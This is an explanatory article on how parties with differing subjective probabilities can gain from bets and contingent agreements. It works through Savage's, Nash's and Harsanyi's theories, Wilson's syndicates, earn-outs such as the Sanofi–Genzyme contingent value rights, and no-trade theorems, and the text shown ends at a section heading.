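# Bargaining between principals with different subjective probabilities

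## Beliefs, utilities and agreements: the background

Bargaining between principals with different subjective probabilities is a topic in decision theory and economics. It concerns what two or more parties can gain from an agreement when they assign different probabilities to the same events. A *principal* is a party on whose behalf someone makes a decision. Principals are often people, but they can also be families, firms or nations. An *agent* carries out the decision for the principals, and may be a trustee, a manager or a robot, for example.

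Suppose Ann and Ben own a cottage together and want to settle now which of them will decide next spring how to spend the repair money. Their town elects a mayor in the autumn. Ann puts the chance that the sitting mayor wins at 70 percent, and Ben puts it at 40 percent. Neither of them cares who wins, and the result doesn't affect the cottage. They could flip a coin for the right to decide, or Ben could propose that Ann decides if the mayor wins and he decides if the mayor loses. Both can prefer this proposal to the coin, because Ann thinks it gives her a 70 percent chance of deciding and Ben thinks it gives him a 60 percent chance.

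### What a person believes and what a person wants

A *subjective probability* is a number for how confident a person is that something is true. Ann's 70 percent is one, because this election happens only once and the figure rests on Ann's opinion rather than on a long run of identical elections. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the contrast with two kinds of gambling. In roulette, the game fixes the probabilities and everyone uses the same ones, whereas bettors at a horse race must each come up with their own. Economists call the first situation "risk" and the second "uncertainty".

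*Utility* is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) gives a well-known example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and has a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. The outcomes below are Savage's, but the utilities in brackets are invented for the example.

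| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

A cook who thinks the egg has a 5 percent chance of being rotten expects a utility of 9.5 from the bowl, 8.9 from the saucer and 7.05 from throwing the egg away, and so uses the bowl. A second cook with the same tastes puts the chance at 20 percent, expects 8, 8.6 and 7.2, and uses the saucer. The switch from bowl to saucer comes at one chance in eight. A third cook shares the first one's 5 percent estimate but doesn't mind washing up, which raises both saucer outcomes by one point. This cook expects 9.9 from the saucer and so prefers it to the bowl. The second and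 third cooks both use the saucer, one because of a belief and the other because of a taste, and nobody watching them could tell which.

Savage's solution was to look for choices in which a person's tastes cancel out. Suppose we offer someone holding a brown egg and a white egg a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, and promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. Only the dollar depends on the choice, so someone who picks the brown egg thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The method works only if the size of the prize doesn't affect the pick. Savage adopts this as one of his postulates, though he concedes that a person might not bother to think hard for a penny.

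Another of the seven postulates is that preferences do not run in a circle, with a first act preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates will act as if maximising expected utility. According to Mongin and Pivato, the person's choices determine the probabilities exactly, and the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had earlier taken the value of money for granted and derived probabilities from a person's bets, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had taken the probabilities for granted and derived utilities. Savage derived both, which makes beliefs and tastes separate facts about a person, so two people can differ in one and not in the other.

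### Evidence, and plans for acting on it

The rational decision-maker of economics, as Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the figure, maximises subjective expected utility and also revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. A *prior* is the probability a person holds before some evidence comes in, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior of a hypothesis = prior × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ overall probability of the evidence

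Suppose a cook gives an egg a 10 percent chance of being rotten, and believes that 80 percent of rotten eggs float in water and 5 percent of good ones do. If the egg floats, the posterior probability that it is rotten is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. Bayes' rule determines how far the cook's opinion should move from the initial 10 percent, but not what that initial probability should have been.

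The *Bayes factor* is the probability one party gave to an observation divided by the probability the other gave, so it shows which of them expected it more. (Statisticians mostly use the term when comparing two hypotheses; here the hypotheses are the two parties' opinions.) Ann gave the mayor a 0.7 chance of winning and Ben gave her 0.4. If the mayor wins, the factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, or 1.75 to 1 in Ann's favour. If she loses, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, or 2 to 1 in Ben's favour.

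A *policy* is a rule that fixes beforehand which action to take after each possible series of observations. Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, so that "bowl, and toast if that goes wrong" is one act and "bowl, and a restaurant if that goes wrong" is another. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to choose one plan for a whole life, with every contingency covered, and expected people to apply the idea to small, clearly bounded problems instead.

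The cottage is such a problem. Without chance devices, Ann and Ben have four possible policies: Ann always decides, Ben always decides, Ann decides only if the mayor wins, or Ann decides only if the mayor loses. The last two are *conditional agreements*, in which actions or payments depend on something the parties will observe later. The coin flip is a random mixture of the first two.

### Better and worse agreements

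An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. When beliefs differ, this definition leaves open whose probabilities determine who is better off. By the usual convention, which applies from here on unless stated otherwise, each party judges by its own probabilities. The coin flip is then not Pareto optimal for Ann and Ben, since both prefer Ben's offer.

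The moment of judging matters as well. Suppose that a week before the vote Ann sees a private poll. A judgment made before the poll is *ex ante*, one made after the poll but before the count is *interim*, and one made after the count is *ex post*. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which one assesses people's welfare and in whether one allows for their incentives, for instance an incentive to misreport what they know. The same agreement can look quite different from these standpoints. If the poll has the mayor far behind, Ann may no longer like terms that she was glad to accept ex ante. After the count, either Ann or Ben has no say over the repairs and would happily go back to the coin. (The coin has a loser too, once it lands.)

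Pareto optimality rarely narrows the options to one agreement. For example, "Ann decides whatever happens" is Pareto optimal, because any change would leave Ann worse off. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes a way to choose among Pareto-optimal agreements. It starts from the *disagreement point*, what each party gets if the talks fail, and selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. Nash derived this rule from four conditions. No other available agreement may be better for both parties. If the parties would settle on an agreement, they should still settle on it when other options are removed. In a symmetrical situation, the two gains should be equal. Changing the unit of either party's utility should not change which agreement is selected, since the unit is arbitrary.

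Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product, 56. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double both products, so the choice would not change. If the two can also pay each other and the numbers stand for money, Nash shows that they end up with equal profits. In this example, they make the trade with the largest total gain, 18, and use a payment to split it into 9 each.

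This solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two people are dividing ten dollars and care only about the money. If both get nothing when the talks fail, they get five dollars each. If one of them would have four dollars when the talks fail, the product is largest when that person gets seven and the other gets three.

Nash's bargainers never disagree about probabilities. The only chances in his theory are like coin tosses, such as an even chance of a Buick or a Cadillac. The Nash product still makes sense when the parties disagree, provided that each party's gain is an expected gain calculated with that party's own probabilities.

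The economist John Harsanyi came at joint decisions from another side. He imagined an observer who has to rank the options on behalf of a whole group. His theorem dates from 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and has three premises. Each member of the group ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. The observer does so too. And the observer respects unanimity: if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer, and if some prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first. It follows that the observer ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

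W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

with every weight a positive and b a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The premises do not determine how large the weights are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit to explain why the observer's utility is a sum. One person likes apples, another likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In the first prospect, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which one of them gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Both prospects give each person an even chance of the fruit they like, so each person is indifferent between them, and the observer must be indifferent too. If the observer's utility for two coconuts is set at zero, the first prospect is worth half the value of both people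 doing well. The second is worth half the value of only the apple-lover doing well plus half the value of only the strawberry-lover doing well. Since the two prospects are equal in value, the value of both people doing well is the sum of the two separate values.

All three parties to that argument, including the observer, give the coin the same 50 percent chance of landing heads. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. In Mongin and Pivato's presentation, these common probabilities factor out of the formula, so the observer can add up the weighted utilities for each outcome and then average the totals using those probabilities. The formula fails when people with different utilities also hold different probabilities.

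When principals share the same probabilities, a convenient instruction for their agent is to maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities. A principal's *priority weight* is the number by which the agent multiplies that principal's expected utility. An agent acting for Bill and Jack could reproduce Nash's bargain this way, with a weight of 1/12 on Bill's gain and 1/5 on Jack's. The weighted total is 2 for the trade described above and lower for every other barter. Nash's proof relies on the same kind of rescaling.

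### Different utilities, different information, different priors

Two parties can differ in their utilities alone. Ann wants a new roof and Ben wants a new kitchen, and they would still want these things if they agreed about every probability. Much ordinary trade depends on differences like this, including Bill and Jack's swap, which involves no uncertainty.

Their probabilities can also differ because they have different information. Ann and Ben might both have started at 50 percent and agreed on how far to trust a poll, but only Ann has seen the poll. If she shows it to Ben, Bayes' rule gives him the same probability as hers, because they are now applying it to the same numbers.

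Alternatively, Ann and Ben may have read the same polls and newspapers and told each other everything, and she is still at 70 and he is still at 40. They then differ in their priors, which include their opinions about how much a given poll should count. Savage held that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. He suspected that there is "an element in decision apart from taste" that is as little open to dispute as taste is, though he admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He thought that, until someone proves otherwise, nobody should count on reasoning to produce complete agreement. One of his examples was a jury, whose members may assign different probabilities to the facts even though the law gives them common standards of value.

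Most of economics has instead assumed a *common prior*, meaning that people start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted utilities as personal but not probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. In practice, differences in priors and differences in information are mixed together. Ann's 70 percent may rest partly on a poll and partly on a hunch, and Ben, who hears only the number, cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

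## How a difference in probabilities makes a conditional agreement attractive to both sides

Ann thinks the mayor has a 70 percent chance of winning, and Ben thinks the chance is 40 percent. They can use this disagreement most directly by betting. Suppose Ben sells Ann a ticket for 55 dollars and promises to pay her 100 dollars if the mayor wins. Ann values the ticket at 0.7 × 100 = 70 dollars, so she expects to gain 15. Ben expects to pay out 0.4 × 100 = 40 dollars, so he also expects to gain 15.

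The two expected gains add up to 30 dollars, which is the prize times the difference in probability, 100 × (0.7 − 0.4). The price determines how Ann and Ben split this amount. At 45 dollars, Ann expects to gain 25 and Ben 5. One of them refuses if the price is below 40 or above 70. If they get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives a price of 55, because the product of their expected gains is largest there, at 15 × 15.

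The ticket doesn't create any money, though. Ann gains 45 dollars from Ben if the mayor wins, and Ben gains 55 dollars from Ann if the mayor loses. An onlooker who thinks the race is even would expect Ann to lose 5 dollars on average and Ben to gain 5. With any other single probability, the two expected gains would also add up to zero. The 30 dollars appear only when we measure Ann's gain with Ann's probabilities and Ben's with Ben's.

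Ben may wonder whether Ann is so keen because she has seen a poll. If the two share a common prior, this suspicion can be enough to stop the trade, so assume for now that only their priors differ. (In trade that comes from different priors, according to Gagnon-Bartsch, in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, the direction follows the disagreement and not who holds the private information.)

### Dividing control instead of money

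The same reasoning applies to the cottage example, which involves no payment. Suppose deciding on the repairs is worth 10 to whoever decides and 0 to the other party.

| Policy | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann always decides | 10 | 0 |
| Ben always decides | 0 | 10 |
| A coin decides who decides | 5 | 5 |
| Ann decides if the mayor wins, Ben if she loses | 7 | 6 |
| Ann decides if the mayor loses, Ben if she wins | 3 | 4 |

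Both prefer the fourth policy to the coin, even though exactly one person gets the 10 under all five policies. A rule like the fourth is useful to principals who can't or won't pay each other, such as siblings with a shared inheritance or parties in a coalition government.

Ann and Ben can gain from a conditional agreement even if both think the mayor will probably win, because they can still disagree about how probable it is. Suppose Ben raises his estimate to 60 percent while Ann's stays at 70 percent. Letting Ann decide if the mayor wins and Ben decide if the mayor loses is now worth only 4 to Ben, so he would prefer the coin toss. But they could agree to use a spinner if the mayor wins, giving Ann the decision eight times in ten and Ben twice in ten, and to let Ben decide if the mayor loses. Ann then expects 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and Ben expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so both prefer this agreement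 to the coin toss.

### How large the bet should be

Nothing so far limits the size of the bet. If Ann expects to gain 15 dollars on one ticket, she expects to gain 15,000 on a thousand of them, but few people would buy a thousand. Most people are *risk-averse*: each additional dollar adds less to their utility than the last, so a large loss lowers their utility more than an equally large gain raises it. The utility added by one more dollar is the *marginal utility*, written u′(c) for a person who already has c dollars.

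Suppose an agent has to divide some joint savings between Ann and Ben, and the division may depend on the election. Write s for the result, p₁(s) and p₂(s) for the probabilities that Ann and Ben give it, c₁(s) and c₂(s) for the amounts they then receive, and w₁ and w₂ for their priority weights. Now let the agent move one dollar from Ben to Ann, but only if result s occurs. This adds about w₁p₁(s)u₁′(c₁(s)) to the weighted total of expected utilities and takes away about w₂p₂(s)u₂′(c₂(s)). If the first amount is larger, the agent should move the dollar, and if it is smaller, the agent should move a dollar the other way. At the best division there is nothing left to move, so for every result s

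w₁ p₁(s) u₁′(c₁(s)) = w₂ p₂(s) u₂′(c₂(s)),

provided that both of them receive something in every case.

When the principals share the same probabilities, p₁(s) and p₂(s) cancel and only the weights and marginal utilities remain. Economists know that shorter version as the Borch rule, and Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026), in *Betting under Common Beliefs*, credit it to Karl Borch's work of 1962 and Robert Wilson's of 1968. With different probabilities, we can divide both sides by w₂p₂(s)u₁′(c₁(s)) and get

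u₂′(c₂(s)) ÷ u₁′(c₁(s)) = (w₁ ÷ w₂) × (p₁(s) ÷ p₂(s)).

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. If the total to divide is the same under both results, Ann's share is larger after the result that she thought more likely than Ben did.

As an example, suppose the savings are 3,300 dollars, the weights are equal, and both have logarithmic utility, so that u(c) = ln c and u′(c) = 1/c. (With this utility, going from 100 to 200 dollars is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.) The condition then implies that Ann's amount divided by Ben's equals the Bayes factor.

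| | Bayes factor | Ann receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor wins | 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 7/4 | 7/11, or 2,100 | 4/11, or 1,200 |
| The mayor loses | 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 1/2 | 1/3, or 1,100 | 2/3, or 2,200 |

Ann's expected utility is 0.7 × ln 2,100 + 0.3 × ln 1,100, so the agreement is worth as much to her as about 1,730 dollars for certain. For Ben, the equivalent amount is about 1,726 dollars. Each therefore values the agreement at about 52 percent of the savings, compared with 50 percent for an even split. If neither minded risk, they would bet all the savings, and Ann would expect 2,310 dollars and Ben 1,980. Risk aversion removes most of this gain, but both still prefer the agreement to an even split.

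Both parties can gain from a bet however small their disagreement, as long as utility is smooth and both start without risk. In a very small bet, a dollar won matters almost as much as a dollar lost. If the odds lie between the two parties' probabilities, each party's expected gain grows in proportion to the stake, while the loss from bearing risk grows with the square of the stake. Cutting the stake to a tenth therefore cuts the expected gain to a tenth but the loss from risk to a hundredth, so a small enough bet is always worthwhile. Beißner and colleagues state the general result for people who maximize expected utility and face no risk as a group. Starting from full insurance, where nobody's income depends on the outcome, a bet can make everyone better off if and only if their beliefs differ.

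The gain can be tiny, however. If Ann thinks the mayor has a 51 percent chance and Ben thinks 50, the best division of the 3,300 dollars differs from an even split by less than 17 dollars, and that difference is worth about eight cents to each of them.

### Wilson's syndicates

Ann and Ben's savings are a fixed sum, but partners often have to choose a risk together as well as divide the result. For example, partners who will share the profit or loss may have to decide whether to drill for oil. Robert Wilson called such a group a syndicate, and *The theory of syndicates* (Wilson, 1968) gave the subject its name. A year earlier, *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) had shown that, in a special case, the group acts like a single person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members.

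The sharing condition makes this easy to see for one kind of utility, u(c) = −e^(−c/t), under which a person's willingness to gamble doesn't depend on wealth. The number t is the person's risk tolerance. Solving the condition for Ann's amount gives

c₁(s) = t₁/(t₁ + t₂) × total(s) + t₁t₂/(t₁ + t₂) × ln(p₁(s) ÷ p₂(s)) + constant.

The first term is a fixed fraction of the venture's earnings, and the more risk-tolerant partner takes the larger fraction. The second term is a side bet between Ann and Ben, and it disappears if they agree on the probabilities. The constant depends on their priority weights.

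When Ann and Ben choose between ventures whose profits depend on the election, they will act as though the mayor's chance of winning were a compromise between her estimate of 70 percent and his of 40 percent. If they have equal risk tolerance, the compromise is 55.5 percent. If Ann's tolerance is three times Ben's, it is 63 percent, because she takes more of the risk and her estimate gets more weight.

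Ann's amount here is linear in the total, so each extra dollar of profit adds the same number of cents to her share. Wilson's main result linked linear sharing to syndicates whose members disagree. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. When beliefs differ, linear sharing is sufficient for a syndicate to exist, but it is necessary only if the group must be able to form a syndicate whatever its members believe.

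### Why people often don't bet

Disagreement alone does not always lead people to bet. Beißner and colleagues cite the economist Antoine Billot and his co-authors, who pointed out that real economies contain far less betting than the theory predicts.

One reason is the cost of making an agreement. Nobody will draft a contract to gain eight cents, and even the 30 dollars that Ann and Ben expect from their ticket wouldn't pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

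Another is that utility may not be smooth. Suppose that for both Ann and Ben a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained, even for small amounts. Ann will then pay at most about 54 dollars for the ticket, while Ben wants at least 57, so they can't agree on a price. A smaller ticket doesn't help, because her maximum and his minimum shrink in the same proportion.

Billot and his co-authors looked instead at people who don't have one exact probability in mind. Suppose Ann will commit only to a range of 50 to 80 percent and Ben to 30 to 60, and each judges a bet by the least favorable number in their range. Ann will pay no more than 50 dollars for the ticket, and Ben will accept no less than 60. They won't trade the other way round either. Their best guesses may still be far apart, but because the ranges overlap, there is no bet that both would take.

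Options that the parties can't divide are also a problem. In the version of the cottage example where Ben's probability is 60 percent, the agreement needed a spinner. If he and Ann won't accept anything more elaborate than a coin toss, they can't make that agreement and have to settle for the coin toss.

Finally, someone has to be able to tell whether the event has happened. Ann and Ben may disagree sharply about whether the mayor takes bribes, but a ticket on that question is useless if nobody ever finds out. They could bet instead on whether a court convicts her, which is public, but that is a different event and they may hardly disagree about it.

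### Betting without different beliefs

Beißner and colleagues also show that people can bet with each other when they agree on every probability. In their model, the group's total wealth is fixed and all but one of the members maximize expected utility. The remaining member ranks outcomes from worst to best and distorts their probabilities when evaluating them, typically giving too much weight to the best and worst outcomes. Economists call this *rank-dependent utility*.

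One of the distortions they study turns a probability p into exp(−(−ln p)^α). If α is 1, nothing changes. If α is 0.8, a 1 percent chance of the top prize gets a weight of about 3.4 percent. Suppose two people both know that the chance of winning 1,000 dollars is 1 percent. Leaving risk aversion aside, someone with an α of 0.8 would value that chance at about 34 dollars. The other person, who doesn't distort probabilities, expects the prize to cost 10 dollars on average and will happily sell the chance for 20.

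The model's optimal agreements have the same pattern. In the three-person example with α at 0.8, everyone's income is steady about 90 percent of the time. In the remaining cases the person with distorted weights wins, sometimes a lot, and the other two pay, in return for a small steady income the rest of the time. Oddly, a stronger distortion of this kind shrinks the range of cases the bet covers. If α is above 1, the roles switch, and the person with distorted weights accepts a small chance of a large loss in exchange for a steady income.

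So two people who bet with each other may still agree about the probabilities. The results are theoretical and don't measure how much real betting comes from distorted weights rather than different beliefs. The paper treats the distortion as a mistake and considers paying for statistical education to correct it, which would move the group back towards full insurance.

### Bets, insurance and swaps

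An insurance contract also pays out only if some event happens, but it doesn't require the two sides to disagree about the probability. Suppose Ann works for the mayor and will lose 1,000 dollars of income if the mayor loses. She and Ben both put the chance of that at 30 percent. Ann might pay Ben 320 dollars for a promise of 1,000 if it happens. Ben, who is wealthier and can bear the risk more easily, expects to make 20 dollars, and Ann gets a steadier income. This trade moves an existing risk to someone who minds it less, whereas a bet creates a new risk for both sides.

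Disagreement can even prevent insurance. If Ben thinks the mayor has a 60 percent chance of losing, he will want at least 600 dollars for a promise that Ann thinks will cost him 300 on average, so she may decide to go without insurance.

A swap based on different tastes, such as Bill and Jack's barter, can look exactly like a bet on paper. Ann values "a dollar if the mayor wins" at 0.7 and "a dollar if she loses" at 0.3, while Ben values them at 0.4 and 0.6. If those were the values they put on apples and pears, they would make the same trade for the same apparent gain. However, Ann and Ben cannot both be right about the mayor, whereas liking apples is not a belief that could be wrong, so some economists doubt that the gain from a bet is real.

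A rough test of whether an agreement depends on a difference in probabilities is to imagine that both parties adopt the same ones. Insurance and trades based on different tastes would still make sense, but a pure bet wouldn't. Many contracts combine these purposes. For example, Spier and Prescott (2018), in *Contracting on Litigation*, describe litigants who can use one contract to reduce the risk of a trial, to speculate on its result, or both.

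It can also be hard to tell a bet from an incentive. Economists usually explain profit-sharing as a way to make employees work harder. In *Speculative Contracts*, Eliaz and Spiegler offer another explanation: the worker is more optimistic about the firm than the employer is. An employer who offers a choice between a fixed wage and a share of the profits then learns how optimistic each worker is and bets against the optimists.

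### Earn-outs in the sale of a company

Howard Raiffa, in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), brought these ideas to professional negotiators. They advised negotiators to trade on different forecasts, just as they would on different tastes. Negotiation teachers call the resulting agreement a contingent contract. In the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen*, the negotiation scholar Lawrence Susskind argues that such a contract lets the parties "live with" their differences, exposes deceptive claims and avoids litigation.

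The most common business example is the *earn-out*, in which the buyer of a company pays part of the price at the sale and the rest only if the company reaches agreed targets. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million to its owner if regulators approve its new drug and $500 million if they don't. In either case, it would be worth $50 million more to a buyer. The owner puts the chance of approval at 70 percent and so wants at least $850 million. The buyer puts it at 40 percent and won't pay more than $750 million. They can't agree on a fixed price, although a sale would make them better off by a combined $50 million whether or not the drug is approved.

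Suppose the buyer instead pays 525 million at the sale and another 500 million on approval. If the regulators approve the drug, the owner receives 1,025 million for a company that was worth 1,000 million. If they don't, the owner receives 525 million for one that was worth 500 million. The owner and the buyer each gain 25 million either way, so this earn-out isn't a bet. A fixed price would have forced the owner to give up the drug at a price that only a pessimist would accept. The earn-out leaves the drug's risk with the owner, who is glad to keep it.

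They could also add a bet, with the buyer paying 470 million at the sale and 600 million on approval. Each side would then expect to gain 40 million. Of the combined 80 million, 50 million comes from the sale itself and 30 million from the bet. The 30 million is the same kind of gain that Ann and Ben expected from their ticket, and only one side can turn out to be right about it.

The French drug company Sanofi-Aventis used a contract of this type to buy the American biotechnology company Genzyme. *Bridging the Value Gap* (Haggerty, 2022) recounts the negotiations. In July 2010 Sanofi offered 69 dollars a share, 38.4 percent above the price at the start of that month. Genzyme's board refused, partly because it had high hopes for alemtuzumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that the company planned to sell as Lemtrada. Genzyme forecast peak sales of 3.5 billion dollars a year, according to CHEManager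 (2011), while Sanofi expected about 700 million, based on an average of analysts' estimates. Both companies had an interest in these numbers, so the forecasts may not have been honest.

In February 2011 Sanofi-aventis agreed to buy Genzyme. For each share it would pay 74 dollars in cash, about 20.1 billion dollars in all, plus one *contingent value right*, a security that pays its holder if certain conditions are met. Their *Sanofi-aventis to Acquire Genzyme for $74.00 in Cash per Share* (2011) lists the conditions.

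| Condition | Payment per right |
|---|---|
| Genzyme reaches production targets for two other drugs in 2011 | $1 |
| US regulators approve Lemtrada for multiple sclerosis | $1 |
| Sales after launch pass $400 million within set periods | $2 |
| Global sales pass $1.8 billion | $3 |
| Global sales pass $2.3 billion | $4 |
| Global sales pass $2.8 billion | $3 |

Haggerty adds that the approval had to come by the end of March 2014, and that the last three conditions refer to sales over four consecutive quarters. Ten of the 14 dollars therefore depended on annual sales that lay between the two companies' forecasts. Sanofi would have to pay all ten if Genzyme's forecast was right and none if its own was. Sanofi's chief executive called the arrangement an "important value bridge". Investors could trade the rights, and BioCentury's *Playing the CVR* (2011) reported a price of about 2 dollars soon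 after the deal.

Lemtrada won US approval in November 2014, months after the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi pays $315M to settle claims it delayed Lemtrada*. Holders of the rights claimed that Sanofi had deliberately delayed the drug to avoid paying them. The trade publication BioPharma Dive reports that they put their loss at between $708 million and $3.8 billion. Sanofi agreed to pay $315 million without admitting wrongdoing (Sanofi 2019). The holders' trustee estimated that about $107 million would go to legal and funding costs, which left about 88 cents for each right, less than the $2 a holder could have sold one for in 2011.

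Ann and Ben have little influence over who becomes mayor, but Sanofi controlled the development and marketing of Lemtrada. A buyer who owes money if a product succeeds gains less from that success. Haggerty notes that sellers therefore ask for a promise of effort, while buyers want to run their new business as they please. He recommends targets that both sides can easily recognize as met or missed. The Genzyme targets met this standard, but the parties still went to court over whether Sanofi had tried hard enough to reach them.

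Johnson & Johnson had a similar dispute after it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for 5.75 billion dollars. The deal included up to 2.35 billion in earn-outs that depended on regulatory milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026). The regulator then changed the review process for some of these devices, and Auris met none of the milestones. A lower court awarded the former shareholders more than a billion dollars, and the Delaware Supreme Court largely upheld the award, according to *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026). In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the court found that the company had no unwritten duty to pursue the milestones through the tougher review, because the parties could have foreseen the change and written a term for it. But the company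 had also promised in writing to work on the robots as it would on its own "priority" devices, and the court enforced that promise. It also upheld a finding of fraud. The final judgment was about 811 million dollars, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders.

These two disputes are famous, and ordinary earn-outs may go more smoothly. The best figures come from SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026), which draws on the firm's own records of private companies. The firm represents former shareholders after their company is sold.

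| | Outside the life sciences | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| How often sellers received anything | 59% of deals | 22% of milestones |
| Share of the maximum that buyers paid | 21% | 19% |

The first column covers 100 deals from 2021 to mid-2024, and the second covers nearly 350 deals since 2008, leaving out milestones that aren't yet due. Earn-outs are nonetheless becoming more common. Outside the life sciences, they appeared in 24 percent of deals in 2025, up from 17 percent from 2014 to 2022. S&P Global (2025) counted $51.32 billion in sales with an earn-out by private equity and venture capital funds in the year to October 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018.

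A seller who values each promised dollar at 70 cents, as Ann would, will be disappointed on average if buyers pay 21 cents, and even 40 cents would be too high a value. But the figures don't show that sellers are generally too optimistic, because nobody recorded what probabilities the two sides had in mind. Both sides may have thought some targets were unlikely to be met and priced them accordingly, and some buyers may not have tried very hard to meet them. Buyers may also insist on earn-outs when they already know something bad about the product's prospects.

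## When disagreement can support a trade: private information, common priors and speculation

If Ann wants the 55-dollar ticket because she has seen a poll, her offer is news about the election, and Ben should revise his 40 percent before he answers. Ann should wonder in the same way why Ben is willing to sell. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, worked out what happens when both parties think like this. (James Sebenius is also one of the writers who advised negotiators to trade on different forecasts, so he knew both sides of the question.)

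If Ann and Ben share a prior, discussing the bet can be enough to make them call it off, but if they want to bet because their priors differ, they may still want to however long they discuss it.

### A bet that unravels

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives a numerical example that, slightly adapted, fits the mayor's election. Suppose a pollster has sent the mayor one of five confidential reports. The table shows how often each report occurs with each result in 100 equally likely cases.

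| | Mayor wins | Mayor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Report 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Report 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Report 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Report 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ann and Ben both know this table, so they share a prior of 50 percent. Neither has seen the report, but each has a friend in the mayor's office. Ann's friend tells her only whether it is report 1 or 2, report 3 or 4, or report 5. Ben's friend tells him only whether it is report 1, report 2 or 3, or report 4 or 5. Economists call each of these divisions an *information partition*. Ann and Ben each know the other's partition.

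Under the proposed bet, Ben pays Ann a dollar if the mayor wins, and she pays him a dollar if the mayor loses. Suppose the pollster sent report 3. Ann hears "3 or 4", and the mayor wins in 20 of those 30 cases, so she likes the bet. Ben hears "2 or 3", and the mayor loses in 20 of those 30 cases, so he likes it too.

Ann may consider what she can learn from Ben's willingness to bet. If the report is 3, he has heard "2 or 3" and wants to bet. If the report is 4, he has heard "4 or 5", where the mayor loses in 25 of 45 cases, and he still wants to bet. He would agree either way, so she seems to learn nothing from his agreement. Ben can reason the same way about her.

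Now let them discuss the bet in rounds. In each round, they say at the same moment whether they still want it.

1. Both say yes. Ben would have said no to report 1, which gives the mayor an 80 percent chance, and Ann would have said no to report 5, which gives the mayor 20 percent. They can now rule out both reports.
2. Both say yes again. If Ann had heard "1 or 2", she would have worked out by now that it was report 2, which is bad for the mayor, and would have said no. If Ben had heard "4 or 5", he would have worked out that it was report 4, which is good for the mayor, and would have said no. They can now rule out reports 2 and 4.
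3. Only report 3 is left. It gives the mayor an even chance, so neither of them expects to gain, and if they dislike risk at all they both decline.

Ben's first yes didn't change Ann's estimate, because she already knew that it wasn't report 1. But it changed what his second yes meant, which then lowered her estimate from 67 percent to 50.

Milgrom and Stokey have the two parties do all this reasoning silently before they answer. Geanakoplos and Sebenius model the discussion and show that if two parties share a prior and know each other's partitions, talking about whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. As Sonsino (1998) describes the result, one of two risk-neutral parties must refuse within a finite number of rounds. He finds that this generally still holds when people occasionally accept a bet by mistake.

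### Agreeing to disagree

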